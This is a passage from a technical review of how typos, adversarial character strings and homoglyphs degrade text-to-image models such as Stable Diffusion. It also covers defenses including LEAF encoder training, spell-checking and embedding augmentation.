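Gao and colleagues left whole-word replacements out of their main experiments because they changed the prompt's meaning. The two existing programs they tried turned "A white cat" into "A green cat" and "A wooden chair" into "A wooden camera". Changing a single letter can also change the meaning, especially in short words. Of the 100 ways to replace one letter in "ball", about 18 make another English word, such as "bell", "wall" or "bald". Hardly any replacements do so in a long word like "windowsill".

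The similarity threshold in *ProTIP* is meant to exclude typos that change the prompt's meaning. It doesn't seem to do so reliably, since the method's own list of example typos includes "a rad ball", and "rad" is a word. A more serious problem is that the threshold may also exclude typos that people would read correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. If that encoder gives "blal" a vector far from the one for "ball", the filter can reject the typo as a change of meaning, even though any person would still read it as "ball". Typos like this are likely to ruin the picture, so excluding them would make the model look more robust than it is, by an amount that depends on γ.

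Qiu and colleagues used a separate language model, trained to recognize paraphrases, to compare each altered caption with the original. If the two were not similar enough, the program tried again, up to 100 times. This avoids using CLIP to check its own input, but typos can cause errors in a language model too. One of their printed examples changes "filled" to "fillet". They also asked ten volunteers whether altered pairs of images and captions still matched, and the volunteers said that 99% did. Asking people is the right sort of check because they can show whether a reader can tell what the writer wanted. However, the 99% combines pairs with an altered caption and pairs with an altered image, so the figure for typos alone could be lower.

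Chanakya and colleagues (2024) use a simpler rule, which is that the change may not create a new English word. This excludes "read", "bell", "rad" and "fillet", and checking it takes only a dictionary. The rule answers the objection better than a similarity threshold does, though not completely. Changing one letter of "lion" can produce "lyon", which is not an English word but is a city in France that a model could reasonably draw. The rule also excludes real mistakes, such as typing "desert" for "dessert", even when the intended meaning is obvious, as in "a chocolate desert on a plate". Results under this rule therefore apply only to misspellings that produce non-words.

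### Using CLIP to judge CLIP

These experiments use CLIP in several ways, some more troubling than others. *ProTIP* uses it to help decide which typos count and to score the images, and CLIP also encodes the prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Gao and colleagues use it to guide the search and then to score the result.

The scoring is less circular than it sounds, because the scoring model is never given the typo and so can't misread it. It does miss some things, such as word order, and Lee and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIP Scores and human ratings of how well an image fits its prompt. The score therefore accounts for about 18% of the variance in the ratings.

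Scoring errors mostly add noise to the results for random typos, because nobody chose those typos for their scores. A search, however, picks the typos that CLIP scores worst, including some that it scores too low by mistake. Because the scoring model is so similar to the CLIP model used in the search, it can repeat these mistakes and make searched typos look worse relative to random ones than they are.

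Human ratings avoid the problem and exist for both kinds of typo, but the two sets of ratings can't be compared directly. In HEIM, raters used a five-point scale for captions with about one common misspelling each, and found little change. The raters for Gao and colleagues used an unstated scale for different prompts, which had been altered by a search, and found failures most of the time. The same people would have to rate random typos and typos found by a search in the same prompts to measure how much of that difference comes from the search.

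## Which part of the model fails, and what makes it more robust?

A misspelling can affect the image only through the text encoder, so two spellings with exactly the same vectors would lead to the same range of images. But the U-Net may also be at fault. The encoder might change the vectors a lot in response to a trivial typo, in which case one would repair the encoder, or it might change them slightly and the U-Net might be too sensitive to the change, in which case one would repair the U-Net.

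### Five characters chosen without drawing a picture

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, blamed the encoder. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding a "word" of five characters to the prompt, and their search never ran the image generator. It looked only for characters that turned the prompt's text vector as far as possible from its original direction:

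min over x′ of cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

where τ is CLIP's text encoder, x the prompt and x′ the prompt with the added characters. The best of their three search methods lowered the average CLIP Score from 27.7 to 20.3, over 20 prompts with 10 images each. Five random characters lowered it only to 27.1, so the search did about twelve times as much damage as chance. For "A black bicycle against a brick wall", it found a string beginning with "E$9" that produced robots, apparently from the film *WALL-E*. Adding "E" or "WALLE" by hand barely changed the score.

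Zhuang and colleagues could also target a single object. To remove the man from "A snake and a young man", they compared ten sentences with and without "and a young man" and kept only the dimensions of the text vector that changed in the same direction in all ten. A search restricted to those dimensions tended to remove the man and leave the rest of the picture alone.

These results show that changing the text vectors is enough to ruin a picture, but not how strongly the U-Net reacts to a change of a given size.

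### What the slopes can show

Gao and colleagues replied that their own search also attacks the diffusion process. To support this, they ran two more searches. One ignored the images and looked for changes that moved the text vector furthest, much as Zhuang and colleagues had done. The other looked for changes that left the text vector close to the original while the images moved away from it, by maximizing

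[α · g(c′) − β · m(c′)]ᵀ g(c)

where g gives CLIP's text vector and m the average image vector, as before, and α and β are weights. They then plotted the images' CLIP Score against the similarity of the two texts, for perturbation rates from 0 to 80%, and fitted a line for each search. The slope is the number of points the image score falls for each point of text similarity lost.

For typos in ChatGPT prompts, the slope was 0.21 for the search that targeted the encoder and 0.46 for the one that targeted the diffusion process. The paper's own searches fell in between. The same loss of text similarity therefore came with more than twice as much image damage when the search targeted the diffusion process as when it targeted the encoder.

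However, Gao and colleagues say in one sentence that the encoder-only search has the largest slope and in the next that it has the smallest. The figures and the conclusion both fit the second statement. Gao and colleagues also give the largest gap between the two slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 minus 0.21 is 0.25.

Even if the figures are right, a prompt described as "attacking the diffusion process" still has to pass through the encoder. The U-Net could be overreacting to certain small changes in the encoder's vectors. The encoder could also be at fault, because the text similarity compares only one summary vector per prompt, while the U-Net uses the vectors at all 77 positions. A typo could leave the summary vector almost unchanged and still disturb the vector for "ball". The slopes can't distinguish between these explanations. They also depend on what each search is designed to find. A search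 for similar texts with dissimilar images will find such pairs if there are any, and those pairs will make the line steeper.

Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 gives some indirect evidence about the U-Net. The two versions share a frozen text encoder, so any real difference between them must come from the rest of the model. *ProTIP* flagged nearly the same share of random typos as harmful for both, but this is a weak test because the two U-Nets are closely related.

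### A letter from another script

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single Latin letters in prompts with look-alikes from other scripts. With a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike for the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 drew women with the facial features, clothing and jewellery of the corresponding cultural stereotype. A Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens. The effect also appeared in Stable Diffusion, though sometimes less clearly.

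The word "of" contributes little to the picture, so damaging it hardly matters here. The new letter adds its own association, which the encoder has presumably learned from captions containing that script.

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the encoder. They took the difference between CLIP's vectors for Latin and non-Latin characters and added it to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the same culture, although the prompt contained only Latin characters.

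They then trained a copy of the encoder for 500 steps, leaving the U-Net unchanged. They trained it to give a prompt with a look-alike "o" the same vector that the original encoder gave the all-Latin version, and to keep the old vectors for ordinary prompts. This removed nearly all of the cultural shift in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and barely changed image quality (FID went from 17.05 to 17.22). Repairing the encoder is therefore enough for this kind of error, but the training covered only five known characters, and ordinary typos take far more forms.

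A program could also convert look-alikes to Latin letters before the prompt reaches the encoder. Struppek and colleagues point out that this would stop people from writing names and places in their own script.

### Training an encoder on its own worst typos

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, extended the idea to arbitrary small typos. Their method, LEAF, trains a copy f of CLIP's text encoder against the frozen original f₀:

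min over f of Σ max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖², with d(S, S′) ≤ k

For each correctly spelled caption S, the training procedure searches for the misspelling S′ within edit distance k whose vector under the new encoder is furthest from the original encoder's vector for S. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Because the original encoder's vectors are the target, the new encoder can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without retraining the U-Net.

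Finding the worst typo for every caption would take too long, so LEAF uses a two-step attack. It picks 50 random positions in the caption, each either a character or a gap between characters, and tries a space in each one. It then takes the position where the space does the most harm, tries 50 random characters there, and keeps the most harmful one. This takes 100 trials per typo, however long the caption is. On a small CLIP model, a batch of 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with this attack and 118 seconds with a more thorough one called Charmer. The resulting encoders were almost equally robust.

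With one trial per step instead of 50, the attack produces a random typo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this to measure how much the search adds to training. They had CLIP sort news stories by topic while Charmer changed one character in each. Accuracy was 44.5% before training, 54.4% after training on random typos and 63.2% after training on typos found by the search. Random typos thus provided more than half of the benefit, even though the test used a worst-case search.

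The training also needs a rule about which typos to allow. Without one, the search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion drew what the new words meant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopted the ban on new English words from Chanakya and colleagues, and accept a change only if it reduces the number of English words in the caption. A few English words still get through, such as "grads" in place of "grass", because the program's dictionary doesn't contain them.

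The rule helped preserve the encoder's other abilities. CLIP's accuracy at recognizing objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with the rule and to 65.5% without it. Without the rule, the text vectors for different kinds of object also moved closer together, as one would expect if the encoder was learning to ignore the difference between "bear" and "beer". The rule reduced robustness on the news task by about three points, which seems worthwhile.

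LEAF also helped with finding photographs from altered captions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed characters in 1,000 captions to move their vectors towards an unrelated text, and counted how often the right photograph still came first. For the standard CLIP ViT-L/14, this share fell from 49.1% to 37.3% after one character change and to 30.7% after two. For the robust version, it fell from 48.7% to 45.1% and then 40.2%. The robust version also had a hardened image encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text encoder. The largest model they tested this way lost more accuracy on unaltered captions than ViT-L/14 did when made robust, dropping from 60.6% to 56.0%.

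### Replacing only the encoder

The image-generation test does isolate the text encoder, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced only the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both encoders in SDXL, a larger model from the same family. For each version of the model, Charmer searched separately for the typos that changed the text vectors most. The table shows the average CLIP Score against the correct caption. Flickr30k, like MS-COCO, is a collection of captioned photographs.

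| Model and captions | Text encoder | No typo | 1 character | 2 characters | 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, MS-COCO | Original | 31.5 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 17.4 |
| | LEAF | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 20.3 |
| SDXL, MS-COCO | Original | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| | LEAF | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 22.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Flickr30k | Original | 33.3 | 30.7 | 27.7 | – |
| | LEAF | 32.6 | 30.4 | 28.4 | – |
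| SDXL, Flickr30k | Original | 33.9 | 31.2 | 28.3 | – |
| | LEAF | 33.8 | 31.6 | 29.8 | – |

The LEAF encoder scored higher than the original in every case except Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Flickr30k with one character changed, where it scored slightly lower because its score on unaltered prompts was already lower. Relative to each encoder's score on unaltered prompts, the drop was 23 to 36% smaller with LEAF on MS-COCO and 11 to 28% smaller on Flickr30k. The U-Net was the same throughout, so at least that much of the drop must come from the encoder.

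LEAF doesn't make the encoder immune to typos, so we can't assume that the U-Net causes the rest of the damage. The summary vector may also be the wrong thing to repair. With one character changed in an MS-COCO caption, LEAF raised the similarity between the correct and misspelled text vectors from 56 to 87 (out of 100), but the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images rose by only 0.4 points. LEAF's training objective covers only one vector per caption. If the vectors at the individual words still change a lot, the images will suffer even when the summary vector stays close to the correct one. This would also explain part of Gao and colleagues' slopes. Training on all 77 vectors could test this explanation.

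Some of the benefit may also have little to do with typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues included SafeCLIP, an encoder retrained to avoid unsafe images. When one or two characters in the prompt were changed, SafeCLIP reduced the damage nearly half as much as LEAF did on MS-COCO, but not at all on Flickr30k.

### Correcting the prompt first

If a spell-checker restores the original prompt, the typo can't affect any part of the model. *ProTIP* compared three tools on 36 prompts with random typos: Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker, which check spelling, and Gramformer, which also corrects grammar. Autocorrect gave the best results overall.

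According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, earlier work showed that attacks can easily break defences such as spell-checkers by searching for typos that the tool fails to correct. That hardly matters to someone who types "skky" by accident. It matters more to them that a dictionary can't catch "a read ball" or "a chocolate desert on a plate", where every word is correctly spelled. A spell-checker may also "correct" an artist's name or an invented word that the user meant to type.

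A language model that rewrites the whole prompt could use the context to fix such errors, but it might also add details nobody asked for. A fair test would have to separate the two effects, for example by comparing rewritten prompts with and without typos. *ProTIP*'s comparison did not include a general-purpose language model, so it doesn't show whether one would beat Autocorrect.

### Training the image generator instead

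Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, argue that researchers should measure the image generator's robustness separately from the encoder's. They corrupt the vectors after the encoder has produced them, either by setting some of the token vectors to zero or by multiplying them by random numbers.

In their illustration of the second method, damage to 10% of the tokens ruined the picture completely. But the random numbers had a standard deviation of 100, so a typical number in an affected vector became dozens of times larger or smaller than it should be. A typo is unlikely to change the vectors that much.

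They then used both kinds of damage in training to see whether this made Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL more robust. They taught each model to draw particular objects, such as a certain backpack, from a few photographs. They then gave it misspelled prompts like "a phoo of sks bakcpack", where "sks" is a made-up name for the object, and measured how far the picture was from a training photograph. The models trained with damaged vectors did better than the ordinary ones in 65% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3 and 66% for SDXL.

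These results are what one would expect if the training had no effect. In the paper's tables, a win means that either of two specially trained models came closer than the ordinary one. If all three models performed equally well, each would come first about a third of the time, so the pair would win about 67% of the time.

*Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026) also blanks out parts of the prompt's vectors, but does so to create bad examples. It pairs a picture made from the intact vectors with one made from the damaged vectors and trains the model to prefer the first. This may improve pictures in general, but it doesn't obviously train the model to draw a good picture from a bad prompt.

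### Newer text encoders

Many newer image generators no longer rely on CLIP alone. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a language model from Google, to two CLIP encoders, and some later models use larger language models. Language models don't necessarily solve the problem, even though their training data includes a lot of misspelled text. T5, which Imagen already used in 2022, is as "character-blind" as CLIP's encoder.

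Tran and Rossetto provide some evidence that the choice of text encoder affects robustness to everyday errors. Their video-search test included keyboard slips, swapped letters and changes of punctuation, which are much closer to what people type than the digits and symbols LEAF's attack inserts. Rankings were most stable for two models, one with a LEAF encoder and one that uses the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 as its encoder. LEAF's training therefore seems to carry over from contrived typos to ordinary ones. The Llama model was also the most robust to paraphrases, but did poorly on queries cut down to their keywords.

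They also measured brittleness, the ratio (on a logarithmic scale) of the change in ranking to the distance the text vector moved. It was highest for the most trivial edits, such as an added full stop. However, a changed ranking is not necessarily a worse one. A million video frames may include hundreds of good matches for "a red ball", and a different selection of them would count as instability. The Llama model also differs from the others in more than its text encoder, so the test can't show that a language model alone would make an image generator robust.

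In an example from Martirosyan and Karmanov, Stable Diffusion 3 itself produced a dog from "An image of dog in black" but a person from "An image of dg in blak". Their tables also list results on more prompts for the model without the special training. For one of the dogs, the distance from the training photograph averaged 0.019 over the 29 prompts that spelled "dog" correctly and had errors elsewhere. It averaged 0.032 over the 20 prompts that misspelled "dog", mostly as "dg" or "do". For a cat, all 13 misspelled prompts left the word "cat" intact, and all of them produced a picture closer to the photograph than the correctly spelled prompt did.

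So T5 did not fully protect Stable Diffusion 3 from typos in the word that names the subject, but typos in "photo" or "of" seem to have been harmless. These numbers come from a 2024 model that had just been trained to draw the same object from almost the same prompt, and a typo leaves little of a short word like "dog" to recognize. We can't infer from them how the image generators of 2026 would handle a misspelled word in a longer, unfamiliar prompt.
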